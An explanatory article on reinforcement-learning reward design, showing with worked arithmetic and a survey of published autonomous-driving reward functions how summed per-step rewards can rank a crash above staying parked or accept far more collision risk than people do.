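# How summed per-step rewards can contradict intended preferences in reinforcement learning

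## Rewards, returns and the ranking they imply

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, receives a numerical score, the reward, after each action. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase the sum of its rewards. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, the computer scientist Knox lists playing Go, cooling data centres and fine-tuning language models among the method's successes.

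The designers of a reinforcement learning system choose the rule that produces the reward, and they usually want several things at once. A car, for example, should reach its destination without hitting anything. The rule has to put both aims on one numerical scale. Training then increases the total reward over a whole run, which can produce behaviour the designers would reject if they saw it.

### Steps, trajectories and returns

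At each step the environment is in some state, which for a simulated car might be its position, its speed and the traffic around it. The agent picks an action, such as a steering angle, and the environment moves to a new state. The reward function gives the agent a number after each step, usually based on the old state, the action and the new state. A trajectory is the complete sequence of states and actions from start to end. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The environment involves chance, and often the policy does too, so a single policy can produce many trajectories, each with its own probability.

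Many tasks come in episodes: one drive, say, or one game. An episode ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, after which it receives no more reward. The horizon is the number of steps that the sum of rewards covers. That sum is the return:

G(τ) = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹·rₙ

Here τ (tau) is the trajectory, n is the horizon and r₁ is the reward after the first step. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum. With γ = 0.9, three rewards of 1 sum to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Discounting keeps the total finite in tasks with no natural end. For example, at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on every step forever sums to 100.

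Since a policy can produce many trajectories, its score is an average. The expected return of a policy π multiplies the return of each trajectory by the probability that π produces it, and adds up the results:

J(π) = Σ P(τ | π) · G(τ)

Reinforcement-learning algorithms search for a policy that makes J as large as possible.

Most reward functions are weighted sums of terms, each representing one aim, so a return sums over both terms and steps. Lunar Lander, a standard exercise in which the agent must land a simulated craft between two flags, has eight such terms. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that their default weights differ vastly in scale. A designer can tell from the weights how the terms compare within one step, but not how many times each term will contribute to the return in an episode.

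### A ranking that exists before any training

A reward function and a discount factor together give every trajectory a return, G, and these returns rank the trajectories. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) defines the ranking for trajectories that share a starting state, with A ranked at least as high as B exactly when G(A) ≥ G(B). The paper extends the rule to gambles (probability distributions over trajectories) by comparing expected returns. Each policy produces such a distribution, so the ranking covers policies too.

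The ranking exists before anyone picks a learning algorithm or runs a simulation. Knox recommends thinking of a reward function as a way to order policies from best to worst, rather than using the familiar picture of an agent pursuing reward. Any edit to the reward function may change that order.

The ranking of trajectories depends on the discount factor as well as the rewards. Suppose one trajectory gives a reward of 1 immediately and another gives a reward of 2 ten steps later. Without discounting, the second ranks higher. At γ = 0.9, its reward adds only about 0.70 to the return, so the first ranks higher.

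Both Knox and Muslimani's group use a small driving example. It has three drives. In one the car reaches its destination safely, for a return of 10. In another it stays parked, for a return of 0. In the remaining one it crashes, for a return of −50. Success ranks above staying parked and staying parked ranks above a crash, which is the order that almost anyone would give. Now add a gamble that ends in success 90% of the time and in a crash 10% of the time. Its expected return is

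0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 9 − 5 = 4

Four is more than zero, so the gamble ranks above leaving the car where it is.

Would a passenger agree? Someone who drives to work and back five days a week makes ten trips, and at these odds should expect about one crash a week. Knox marks the ranking as a mismatch with the human one, and for an ordinary commute it is hard to see who would dispute that. (A race to hospital with a dying patient might be another matter. The returns encode a judgement about what is at stake, and people have to supply it.)

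Comparing the three drives alone would not have exposed the fault. Returns of 10, 0 and −5,000 rank them in the same order, yet give the gamble an expected return of 9 − 500 = −491, far below the 0 for staying parked. Comparing gambles, unlike ranking guaranteed outcomes, shows how much worse one outcome is than another. Here, the crash would need a return below −90 for the gamble to rank below staying parked. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, used comparisons of this kind to test published reward functions.

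The usual justification for ranking gambles by their average, rather than by their worst case, for instance, is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) restates for trajectories. The theorem places four conditions on a person's preferences. The person can compare any two gambles, if only to call them equally good. Their preferences do not run in a circle. If they prefer A to B, they also prefer a gamble between A and C to one that has B in place of A, with the same probabilities. And for any outcome that lies between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good to them. A score for trajectories whose expected value reproduces the person's ranking of gambles exists if and only if all four conditions hold. The score is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

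The theorem supplies a score for the trajectory as a whole. The reward hypothesis makes the further claim that rewards given at each step can add up to the right score. Bowling and colleagues trace it to Richard Sutton in 2004. In their textbook, Sutton and Andrew Barto say that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected value of the cumulative sum of one numerical signal that the agent receives. The hypothesis has exceptions, since Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved that no reward function based on the latest step alone can capture certain tasks. Even where the hypothesis holds, so that a suitable reward function exists, the designer may have written a different one.

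### What counts as an aligned reward function

Knox defines an aligned reward function as one whose expected returns rank trajectories and gambles as the people concerned do. He acknowledges the definition's main assumption, that people have such a ranking. For driving, Knox and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, manufacturers and regulators among the stakeholders, and expect the weight of each to vary by vehicle and region.

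No one can write out a complete ranking, so a practical check uses a sample. Muslimani and colleagues take a set of trajectory pairs that a person has judged, and call a reward function human-aligned if it gives the preferred trajectory a strictly higher return in every pair. A single failed pair proves that the reward function is faulty, but passing every pair doesn't prove that it is correct, because the sample may have missed a pair it would fail. For example, the returns of 10, 0 and −50 would have passed a check whose sample included no gambles.

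A reward function can rank the best trajectory first and still misorder the rest. Knox describes a grid in which the agent should reach a goal cell in the shortest average time. A reward of −1 per step matches this aim, because the return is then the negative of the travel time. He contrasts it with a reward of 0 for each move towards the goal and −1 for any other move, which counts wrong moves instead of time. The fastest route still has the highest return. But suppose that a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. An otherwise direct run that bumps into a wall three times wastes three steps and has a return of −3. One that moves away from the goal twice wastes four steps, two out and two back, but has a return of −2, so it ranks higher despite being slower.

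Some definitions of alignment consider only the policies an objective ranks highest. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) uses one such definition, which assumes that every sequence of states is either acceptable or not. An objective counts as aligned if every policy whose expected return is within ε of the maximum produces acceptable sequences with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε and δ are small numbers. How the objective ranks policies outside that margin does not affect whether it counts as aligned.

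In the three-drives example, whether the objective passes this test depends on what the car can do. If some policy always drives safely, its return is 10. Any policy within ε of that return crashes on at most ε/60 of its trips, because replacing a success with a crash lowers the return by 60, so the objective passes when ε is small. On icy roads, where even the best driving crashes one time in ten, the same reward function makes the 90/10 gamble the best available policy, with an expected return of 4 against 0 for staying parked. The objective then selects a car that crashes on one trip in ten. Under a definition based on the full ranking, the objective is faulty in both settings, because it wrongly ranks the gamble above staying parked whether or not a better policy is available.

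Agents in training also spend much of their time following policies that are far from optimal. Muslimani and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that a definition based on optimal policies is too narrow when an agent keeps learning while in use and its performance over its whole lifetime matters. Requiring a full ranking is strict, and few reward functions are likely to meet the requirement exactly, but a designer can look for violations with pencil and paper.

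### A wrong ranking or a poor learner

When a simulated car keeps crashing, the reward function may rank crashing too high, or it may be sound and the learning algorithm may have failed to find the policies it ranks highest. The car's behavior can look identical in both cases, but comparing returns distinguishes them. If the crashing drives earn a higher return than safe drives would have, the reward function is at fault, and a better algorithm will make the car crash more reliably. If they earn a lower return, the remedy is better training.

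This comparison requires returns, but only three of the eight driving papers that Knox and colleagues checked for them reported any. The others judged their policies by different measures, which makes it hard to say how many of the collisions came from imperfect learning and how many from the reward itself.

In AI safety, whether a reward function is sound is a question of outer alignment. Knox says he could find no precise definition of the term and takes it to mean that the optimiser has been given the right problem, whatever solution it then produces. Summed rewards that contradict people's preferences are a failure of outer alignment. A perfect learner does not correct them, and will find the misranked behaviour sooner than a less capable one.

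### Why designers reward small steps at all

The simplest way to avoid a sum that contradicts intended preferences would be to reward very few things. If an agent receives 1 for winning a game and 0 for everything else, its expected return is its probability of winning, which is hard to misread. Knox recommends returns with this kind of plain meaning.

Agents learn badly from such rewards. A car that begins by steering mostly at random will almost never arrive. While every attempt returns 0, the algorithm has no evidence that any policy it tries is better than another. When the car does arrive, the algorithm must work out from a single number which decisions helped, and a ten-minute drive at ten decisions a second contains 6,000 of them. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Muslimani and colleagues observe that sparse reward functions, which rarely give feedback, are easy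 to understand and implement, but that practitioners use them less often because current algorithms struggle with infrequent signals. Practitioners turn instead to dense reward functions, which give feedback on many or all steps.

Some of that feedback measures things people care about in their own right, such as the fuel a car burns. Other terms, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane, are shaping rewards, which speed up learning by hinting at how to drive well but do not measure the outcome wanted. Knox and colleagues explain that giving up a little of one real aim to gain more of another is an improvement if the weights are right, but giving up part of a real aim to collect more shaping reward raises the return while making the driving worse. They add that shaping can visibly speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent could ever reach, so the designer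 sees only the benefit.

According to Knox, most reinforcement-learning problems have a single reward function with the shaping already mixed in. A reward for progress is hard to classify, because each metre towards the destination is partly something the passenger wants and partly a hint about which way to go. The car can collect that reward at every step, but it incurs the penalty for an episode-ending crash only once.

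## When many small rewards outweigh one large penalty

Knox illustrates the problem with two cars over five steps. One makes progress for four steps, receiving +1 for each, then crashes on the fifth and receives −1. The other stays parked and receives 0 at every step. The first car's return is 4 − 1 = +3 and the parked car's is 0, so the reward function ranks crashing above staying parked.

Raising the tiny penalty in this example corrects the ranking only for shorter drives. With a penalty of 5, the same drive has a return of −1 and correctly ranks below parking, but a car that makes progress for six steps before crashing has a return of +1 and ranks above parking.

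### The break-even length

Let r be the reward for each step of progress, C the size of the penalty for a crash, and T the number of steps of progress before the crash. C enters the sum only once, so without discounting the return is

G(crash) = r·T − C

Staying parked has a return of 0, as long as the reward function has no penalty for each step of delay. The crash therefore ranks above parking when r·T > C, which means when

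T > C/r

If each step of progress earns r and a crash loses C, a drive that ends in a crash breaks even with parking after C/r steps. With r = 1 and C = 50, a drive that crashes after 50 steps ties with parking, and one that crashes after 51 scores higher. At ten steps a second, that is about five seconds of driving.

If drives can be arbitrarily long, no fixed penalty C is large enough, because r·T grows without limit. If the designer knows that no drive lasts longer than N steps, any C above r·N gives every drive that ends in a crash a lower total reward than parking. The designer can also limit the total reward for progress. Knox and colleagues consider a term that rewards the fraction of the route covered in each step. These fractions add up to 1 over a completed trip of any length, so any crash penalty above 1 would be enough. But they point out that this term gives a taxi service that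 always drops its passengers halfway the same reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, and they would much rather use the second.

Designers can miss the break-even length because they think about one step at a time. Knox describes a study in which reinforcement-learning experts wrote rewards for a simulated agent that needs food and water. About 83% of them chose rewards by ranking the agent's states from best to worst. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The ranking is sensible, but these numbers make four steps of being only hungry (1.2 in total) worth more than one step with both needs met. The participant's stated reasoning did not consider totals.

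### A published driving reward

Min, Kim and Huh (2019), in *Deep Distributional Reinforcement Learning Based High-Level Driving Policy Determination*, trained an agent to choose when a simulated car on a highway should change speed or lane. The appendix of Knox and colleagues lists the four terms of its reward function:

- (v − 40)/40 at each step, where v is the speed in km/h and always lies between 40 and 80, so that the term runs from 0 to 1
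- +0.5 for overtaking another vehicle
- −0.25 for changing lane
- −10 for a collision, which ends the episode

At 80 km/h the car receives a reward of 1 per step, so ten steps cancel the collision penalty and an eleventh makes the total reward higher than for not driving at all. At 60 km/h it receives 0.5 per step and needs twenty steps to cancel the penalty. The simulator's project page, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Self Driving Car Control*, reports an average speed of 75.0 km/h for an agent trained with both a camera and a laser scanner. At that speed the car receives about 0.88 per step, which offsets a collision by the twelfth step.

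The project page and the appendix differ on some of the smaller terms. The project page lists a penalty of 0.5 for as long as a lane change lasts and a further 0.1 for ignoring a safety warning. The speed and collision terms are the same in both, so the ten-step figure holds for a car that keeps its lane.

Knox and colleagues also estimated the return for a whole drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway. They assumed a route of 1 km, a steady 80 km/h, 30 steps per second, and 17 overtakes per kilometre with one lane change for each. Half the route then takes 22.5 seconds, or 675 steps:

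675 (speed) + 4.25 (overtaking) − 2.125 (lane changes) − 10 (collision) = 667.1

The paper gives this sum as 673.9, although its listed terms add up to 667.1. The difference doesn't affect the ranking, because not driving has a return of 0. The comparison is with not driving at all because the simulated car cannot go slower than 40 km/h, and stopping on a highway would be unsafe. The penalty would have to exceed 677, nearly 68 times its actual size, for this crash to rank below not driving. Of the nine reward functions checked in the paper, this is one of seven that rank a crash above not driving.

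A safe drive over the full kilometre at 80 km/h has a return of about 1,354, twice that of the crash, so an agent that can drive safely at top speed has an incentive to do so. But the reward function ranks crashing halfway at 80 km/h above arriving safely at 50 km/h. At 50 km/h the car earns 0.25 per step and takes 72 seconds, or 2,160 steps, to cover the kilometre, for a return of 540. Under the same assumptions, and with no overtaking by the slower car, every safe drive at a steady speed below about 53 km/h ranks below the crash.

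Min and colleagues added a separate collision-avoidance function because a trained network can still take unexpected actions. The project page describes safety functions that slow the simulated car behind a vehicle in front and block lane changes when another car is alongside. Because these functions also help prevent collisions, a low collision rate in such a system is weak evidence that its reward function ranks collisions correctly.

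### What discounting changes

With a discount factor γ below 1, the T rewards for progress add up to

r + γ·r + … + γᵀ⁻¹·r = r·(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

The crash comes after all of them, so its penalty counts as γᵀ·C. Setting the rewards above the penalty and solving for T gives the discounted version of the break-even condition:

T > ln(1 + C·(1 − γ)/r) / ln(1/γ)

For r = 1, C = 50 and γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 40.3, so a crash after 41 steps of progress outranks parking. Without discounting, it would take 51 steps. Over 41 steps, discounting reduces the total reward from 41 to 33.8, a loss of 18%, and the penalty from 50 to 33.1, a loss of 34%. The penalty loses more because all of it comes at the end of the drive, where the discount is heaviest.

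Larger penalties suffer much more. The table gives the number of steps of progress from which a crash outranks parking, for r = 1.

| Discount factor | C = 50 | C = 1,000 | C = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 51 | 1,001 | 1,000,001 |
| 0.999 | 49 | 693 | 6,906 |
| 0.99 | 41 | 239 | 917 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 44 | 110 |

The break-even length grows in proportion to the penalty when rewards are undiscounted, but only logarithmically when they are discounted. At ten steps a second, a penalty of a million outweighs the summed rewards for almost 28 hours of driving without discounting, but for only a minute and a half at γ = 0.99. Making the penalty much larger is therefore a poor way to ensure that it outweighs the rewards of a long drive.

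A designer may have introduced this discount unintentionally. Knox distinguishes the task's discount factor, which defines the true return, from the one a learning algorithm uses to keep training stable. He recommends no discounting in the definition of any episodic task, partly because people do not discount when they judge outcomes. The algorithm's factor is usually 0.99 or lower. At ten steps a second, a factor of 0.99 cuts a reward to 10% of its value after 22.9 seconds and to 1% after 45.8. So a designer might choose C from the undiscounted formula, based on the longest drive, and then use it with an algorithm that has a far shorter break-even length.

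If the penalty comes first, discounting has the opposite effect. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the road, and the reward function charges a single penalty of 120 for crossing a solid line to get round it. Beyond the lorry, the car earns 1 per step for as long as it drives. Without discounting, it comes out ahead after 121 steps. At γ = 0.99, the rewards can never add up to more than r/(1 − γ) = 100, so waiting behind the lorry forever, for a return of 0, ranks higher than crossing the line. Even with a penalty of 50, the car needs 69 steps to come out ahead, compared with 51 without discounting. The same discount factor can therefore give too little weight to a late disaster and too much to an early penalty relative to the rewards that follow it.

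### How large a penalty is large enough

The break-even length compares whole drives, but comparing the actions at a single step can give a different result. When a car nears an obstacle, the rewards from earlier steps count toward the total whether it brakes or not, so only future rewards can make one action better than the other. A penalty can therefore be large enough to make braking the better choice but too small to make a whole drive that ends in a crash score lower than parking.

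*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) works out the penalty needed for such decisions. Its penalty recurs: after a failure the agent stays in the unsafe state and receives −C at every later step, so an early failure costs more than a late one. The argument assumes that an unsafe action leads to failure within at most H steps. Until then the agent can collect no more than some maximum reward, r_max, at each step. A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can avoid failure forever, and earns at least some minimum, r_min, at each step. The safe action is certain to rank higher if

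r_max·(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ) − γᴴ·C/(1 − γ) < r_min/(1 − γ)

which rearranges to

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, and a skid lasts at most ten steps before impact. Any recurring penalty above 0.106, equivalent at impact to a single penalty of 10.6, is then enough to outweigh the rewards earned during the skid. If 100 steps can pass between the bad decision and the crash, the single penalty has to exceed 173. The required penalty depends on how long the agent can keep earning rewards after the crash has become unavoidable, not on how long it drove before that.

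Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) show in *Safe Value Functions* that some finite penalty always makes the optimal behaviour for a task also satisfy its safety constraints, and that a larger penalty does not harm optimality. They add that designers often cannot compute the smallest penalty that works, since it depends on the rewards, the discount factor and how the environment responds to actions.

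These results concern the best available behaviour where the agent has a safe way to continue, so they do not contradict the claim that no fixed penalty is large enough. With a large enough penalty, a car that can always brake in time should never crash, even if its reward function ranks a long drive with a crash above parking. On the icy roads of the three-drives example, the car has no safe way to keep driving, and the rewards it can expect before a crash count in full.

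Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, observe that too small a penalty can produce agents that enter unsafe states, while too large a penalty slows learning. They look for the smallest penalty under which the optimal policies keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state as low as possible, whatever rewards the task offers, and call it the Minmax penalty. It depends on how much the agent's actions control what happens next and on the environment's diameter, a measure of how many steps it takes to get from one state to another. Their algorithm estimates the penalty while the agent learns the task, so the designer does not have to guess it.

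### Step length and clipping

Two technical choices can change the balance between r and C without anyone editing the reward function.

The duration of a step affects how long a car must drive before its progress rewards offset a crash penalty. If a simulator moves from ten steps a second to twenty and the reward per step, r, stays the same, the car earns twice as much per second of driving, while the crash penalty, C, still applies only once. The break-even point is the same number of steps, but the car reaches it in half the time. With r = 1 and C = 50, it takes two and a half seconds of progress to offset a crash instead of five.

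Min did not know how long a step lasted in simulated time when Knox and colleagues asked, so the break-even time could not be stated in seconds with certainty. Knox and colleagues assumed 30 steps per second, a common default in Unity, the game engine behind the simulator. At that rate, the rewards from ten steps at top speed cancel the penalty for a collision in a third of a second. At ten steps per second, this would take a full second. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, step duration and conditions for ending an episode, so readers of the other nine could not have been sure of the break-even time from the publication alone.

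A designer can avoid the problem by fixing the reward per second and multiplying it by the length of a step, so that halving the step halves r. The discount factor also needs adjusting because it applies once per step. If γ stays at 0.99 when the step is halved, the time in which a reward falls to 10% drops from 22.9 seconds to about 11.5. Changing γ to the square root of 0.99, about 0.995, corrects this. With both corrections, the discounted break-even length for C = 50 goes from 41 steps to 81, which is about four seconds in both cases. A reward for distance needs no correction of r, because the car earns the same reward per metre however many steps it takes.

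Some systems calculate rewards more often than the agent makes decisions. In a 2019 driving system by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, the simulator produces a reward every 100 milliseconds, but the agent acts only every 400. According to Knox and colleagues, the agent receives the sum of the four rewards, which preserves the total reward per second. If it received only the last one, the reward for speed would be a quarter as large, but the penalty for a collision at the end would be unchanged. The discount factor of 0.99 applies once per decision, so a reward about 92 seconds in the future is discounted to 10% of its value. That is four times as far ahead as it would be if the discount applied at every simulator step.

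The other hidden change is clipping, in which some learning algorithms limit rewards to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, so that extreme values do not disrupt training. Knox warns about this with a reward function that gives −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. After clipping, a collision gives −1 and an arrival still gives +1. A car then ranks above one that stays parked if it arrives more often than it crashes, whereas under the original rewards it would have to arrive more than a million times per crash.

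Clipping can also change which outcome has the higher return when rewards are given at every step. Clipping r = 1 and C = 50 to the same range gives r = 1 and C = 1, the values in Knox's two short drives, where two steps of progress outweigh the crash. Dividing every reward by 50 would also bring them into range, but it would give r = 0.02 and C = 1 and keep the break-even length at 50. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes how their returns rank, but clipping can because it does not scale all rewards equally. Clipping happens inside the learning algorithm, so someone who checks only the written reward function will miss it.

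### When the trade is legitimate

A finite break-even length, the number of steps after which small rewards outweigh a penalty, is sometimes correct because people accept small harms to get many small benefits. A delivery van that completes 10,000 deliveries and then scrapes its bumper has done better than one that never left the depot, and a reward function should rank it higher.

People also accept small risks of grave harm. Knox and colleagues point to the value of a statistical life, which government agencies use to weigh costs against deaths. The US Department of Transportation set it at $11.6 million in 2020. The figure reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not a price at which someone may buy a death. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of being killed, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death. Knox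 and colleagues suggest that expressing all the aims of driving in money could spare designers from inventing weights, though they knew of no one who had trained a driving agent that way.

They also give an example of a trade-off between two real aims. A fuel penalty discourages acceleration, even in the rare case where accelerating would avoid a collision. If the weights are right, they expect this to have a negligible effect on the number of collisions, because avoiding one is worth far more than the fuel. If the fuel penalty were a thousand times larger, the result might be a car that doesn't accelerate to avoid a collision, which its designer would reject.

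The reward function of Min and colleagues also implies an exchange rate between collisions and travel time. At 30 steps per second, ten steps at 80 km/h take a third of a second and cover 7.4 metres. At the minimum speed, the same distance takes two-thirds of a second and earns no reward. Under this reward function, saving a third of a second of travel time therefore offsets one collision. Suppose, for illustration, that an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20 and that one collision in a thousand kills somebody. Deaths alone then make the average collision cost $11,600, or 580 hours of travel time, which is about six million times the rate in the reward function. Different assumptions would change that figure considerably, but it is hard to think of any that would close the gap.

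Part of the problem is that small rewards can be given for progress that has little value unless the task is finished. The van's 10,000 deliveries were valuable even if its bumper was later damaged. A passenger whose car crashes halfway through a trip has gained little or nothing from the first half, yet the reward function has already given that half 675 points for speed. The sum therefore offsets the harm of the crash with points for a benefit the passenger never received.

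## Comparing drives and gambles: the survey of driving rewards

The reward function of Min and colleagues is one of many with this fault. Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues and some from respected venues devoted to autonomous driving. They picked ten to study closely, a choice they describe as arbitrary, and asked the authors for details missing from the publications. They trained no agents and got their results by reading the reward functions and calculating returns by hand.

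### Eight checks

The survey applies eight checks to reward functions. A reward function that fails any of the first five has a flaw, while failing one of the last three is only a reason to examine it more closely.

| Check | A reward function fails if | Failure means | Result in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | it rewards a way of driving instead of an outcome, and nobody has shown that this is harmless | flaw | 13 of 19 papers use shaping; none of the 8 studied closely shows it to be safe |
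| Preference ordering | it ranks two trajectories against a clear human consensus | flaw | 7 of 9 fail |
| Indifference point | it accepts more risk than people do | flaw | 9 of 9 fail |
| Learnable loopholes | trained agents behave badly in a way that it rewards | flaw | one mild case |
| Missing attributes | it leaves out an outcome that people care about | flaw | 10 of 10 fail |
| Redundant attributes | two of its terms measure the same outcome | warning | no count |
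| Trial-and-error design | its designer adjusted it until the agent behaved well | warning | all 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | the publication omits part of the problem | warning | 9 of 10 fail |

Knox and colleagues counted missing attributes as a warning in their 2021 preprint and as a flaw in the 2023 journal version. The change is defensible, since a reward function gives no weight to anything it leaves out. But all ten reward functions fail this check, so it does little to separate good ones from bad. The researchers also chose the required outcomes themselves, from collisions and travel time to vehicle wear and the passenger's experience, and they call the exercise highly subjective.

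The check for shaping also involves judgement, and two more papers arguably fail it. For example, one of the ten reward functions has a small penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Another, for a racing game, rewards staying near the middle of the track. Jaritz and colleagues, who designed it, acknowledged that this was part of the reason their cars missed the best racing line. This is the only loophole in the survey, and it is mild. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers had already removed the blatant ones through tuning.

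The survey suggests a way to confirm a suspected loophole. The designer takes a trajectory in which the agent misbehaves, changes it as little as possible to remove the misbehaviour, and calculates both returns. If the original has the higher return, the reward function probably encourages the misbehaviour. This is the preference-ordering check applied to a pair of trajectories derived from the trained agent's behaviour. The check doesn't need a trained agent if the designer can think of a revealing pair.

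### A crash against a parked car

Knox and colleagues chose two trajectories that they expected people to rank the same way. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other, it stays parked. They presume that any appropriate set of stakeholders would, in ordinary circumstances, prefer leaving the car parked to a certain collision.

Nine of the ten reward functions allow the comparison, but in the tenth paper's task a collision appears to be impossible. The nine come from papers published between 2017 and 2020 by Cai, Isele, Chen, Dosovitskiy, Jaritz, Liang, Min, Toromanoff, Wang and their colleagues. The table gives the undiscounted return for each trajectory and for a safe arrival.

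| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Isele (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Chen (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Dosovitskiy (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Jaritz (2018) | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Liang (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Min (2019) | 667.1 | 0 | 1,354 |
| Toromanoff (2020) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Wang (2020) | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |

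The figures come from Knox and colleagues, but the sums for Min and Cai are corrected here. They print −515.71 for Cai's crash, but their own formula gives about −2,342, and only that value fits the result they derive from the sum.

Seven of the nine reward functions rank the crash above the parked car. In most of the seven, the crash earns about half as much as a safe arrival, roughly what half a trip would earn with no collision penalty. Toromanoff's car collects 600 points before the crash and loses 1 for crashing. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, whose paper introduced the widely used driving simulator CARLA, give one point per metre of progress and subtract 0.00002 for a collision that does the maximum damage, which equals the reward for driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. The penalty for leaving the lane completely is 2 points, 100,000 times the penalty for that damage.

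Liang's penalties look severe by comparison, but a car driving at 60 km/h earns them back in less than two seconds. The car loses 100 for hitting a vehicle and another 100 for every step in which it overlaps the opposite lane. Knox and colleagues assume one second of overlap, or ten steps, for a total penalty of 1,100. At every step, the car also receives a reward equal to its speed in km/h, which adds up to 600 a second at 60 km/h. Moving the crash earlier on the route would therefore rarely change the result.

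Cai's and Isele's reward functions rank the crash correctly. Unlike the other seven, they give no positive reward before the car arrives, so a car that crashes halfway has collected nothing to offset the crash. Isele's subtracts 0.01 per step, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 on arrival. Cai's consists only of penalties for time, acceleration and collisions.

Knox and colleagues did not calculate returns for the nine papers outside their close study. They expected a similar proportion of those papers' reward functions to have the order wrong, based on reading them.

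### How much risk a reward function accepts

Ranking a crash below parking is a low bar. A reward function can clear it and still favour driving when a crash is likely, as Knox's example with returns of 10, 0 and −50 did. The indifference point measures how likely. It is the probability of success, p, at which a gamble between a safe arrival and a crash has the same expected return as staying parked:

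p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash) = G(parked)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

With returns of 10, −50 and 0, p = 50/60 = 5/6. At this indifference point, the car arrives safely five times for every crash, and any policy with a higher rate of safe arrival ranks above leaving the car parked.

A probability per trip is hard to compare with human driving, so Knox and colleagues convert it to a distance. For each crash there are p/(1 − p) safe trips, and the crashed trip covers half its route before it ends. The distance driven per collision is therefore

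(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

which here is 5.5 trip lengths. On a ten-kilometre commute, the reward function would rank driving above parking for any car that went more than 55 km between collisions.

The ratio p/(1 − p) also equals the loss in return from crashing instead of parking, divided by the gain from arriving safely instead of parking. In the example, that is 50/10 = 5. A designer who will accept no more than one collision per 2,000 km on the same commute needs a ratio of 199.5 safe trips per crash, so the crash must have a return of −1,995 rather than −50.

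For Isele's reward function, the indifference point is p = 0.835, or about five safe trips per crash. Each trip crosses a junction along a path of about 20 metres, which gives 0.11 km per collision. For Cai's, p is 0.9617, or 25 safe trips per crash. At 40 metres per trip, that is 1.02 km per collision. The other seven reward functions have no indifference point because they rank even a certain crash above parking, so they favour driving at any crash rate.

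To estimate how much collision risk people tolerate, Knox and colleagues used rates of police-reported collisions among American drivers. Drivers aged 50 to 60 travel the farthest between collisions, and those aged 16 and 17 travel the shortest distance. For a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, they multiplied that age group's collision rate by 37, the estimated increase in risk at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more. These figures set rough limits on the risk American society accepts, since it lets 16-year-olds drive but forbids drunk driving.

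None of the nine reward functions requires safer driving than the drunk teenager's. Even under Cai's, the strictest, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the teenager and still be acceptable. That ratio implies that the teenager crashes roughly once per 2,000 km. Isele's collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10 to match that rate.

### How far to trust the numbers

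The calculations leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training, mostly with a factor of 0.99 per step. With each paper's own discount factor, the crash still ranks above parking in all seven. For Isele's reward function, a factor of 0.99 raises the distance per collision only from 0.11 km to 0.14 km.

The drives are also simplified. When a paper did not give its route length, Knox and colleagues assumed 1 km. They also generally assumed that the car travels at a speed that earns the most reward and incurs no incidental penalties. They invite readers to try other assumptions and expect the qualitative results to hold. This expectation is convincing for the comparison with a parked car because the margins are so wide.

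The distances per collision depend more on assumptions. Isele's figure of 0.11 km is based on a road that is one junction after another. If a car met one such junction per kilometre, five safe crossings per crash would mean a collision every five or six kilometres. Changing that one assumption increases the distance fifty-fold, but it is still several hundred times shorter than the drunk teenager's.

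The indifference points of Isele's and Cai's reward functions also depend on the return assigned to a parked car. Knox and colleagues assume that the car stays in the simulation until time runs out and loses points at every step, for a return of −1 under Isele's reward function and −120 under Cai's. For Min's, they assume that nobody deploys the car, for a return of 0. Using 0 for Isele's as well would raise its distance per collision to 0.26 km. Using 0 for Cai's would change it from far too lenient to so strict that no car would be safe enough to drive, because parking would score higher than even a safe arrival, which has a return of −31.4.

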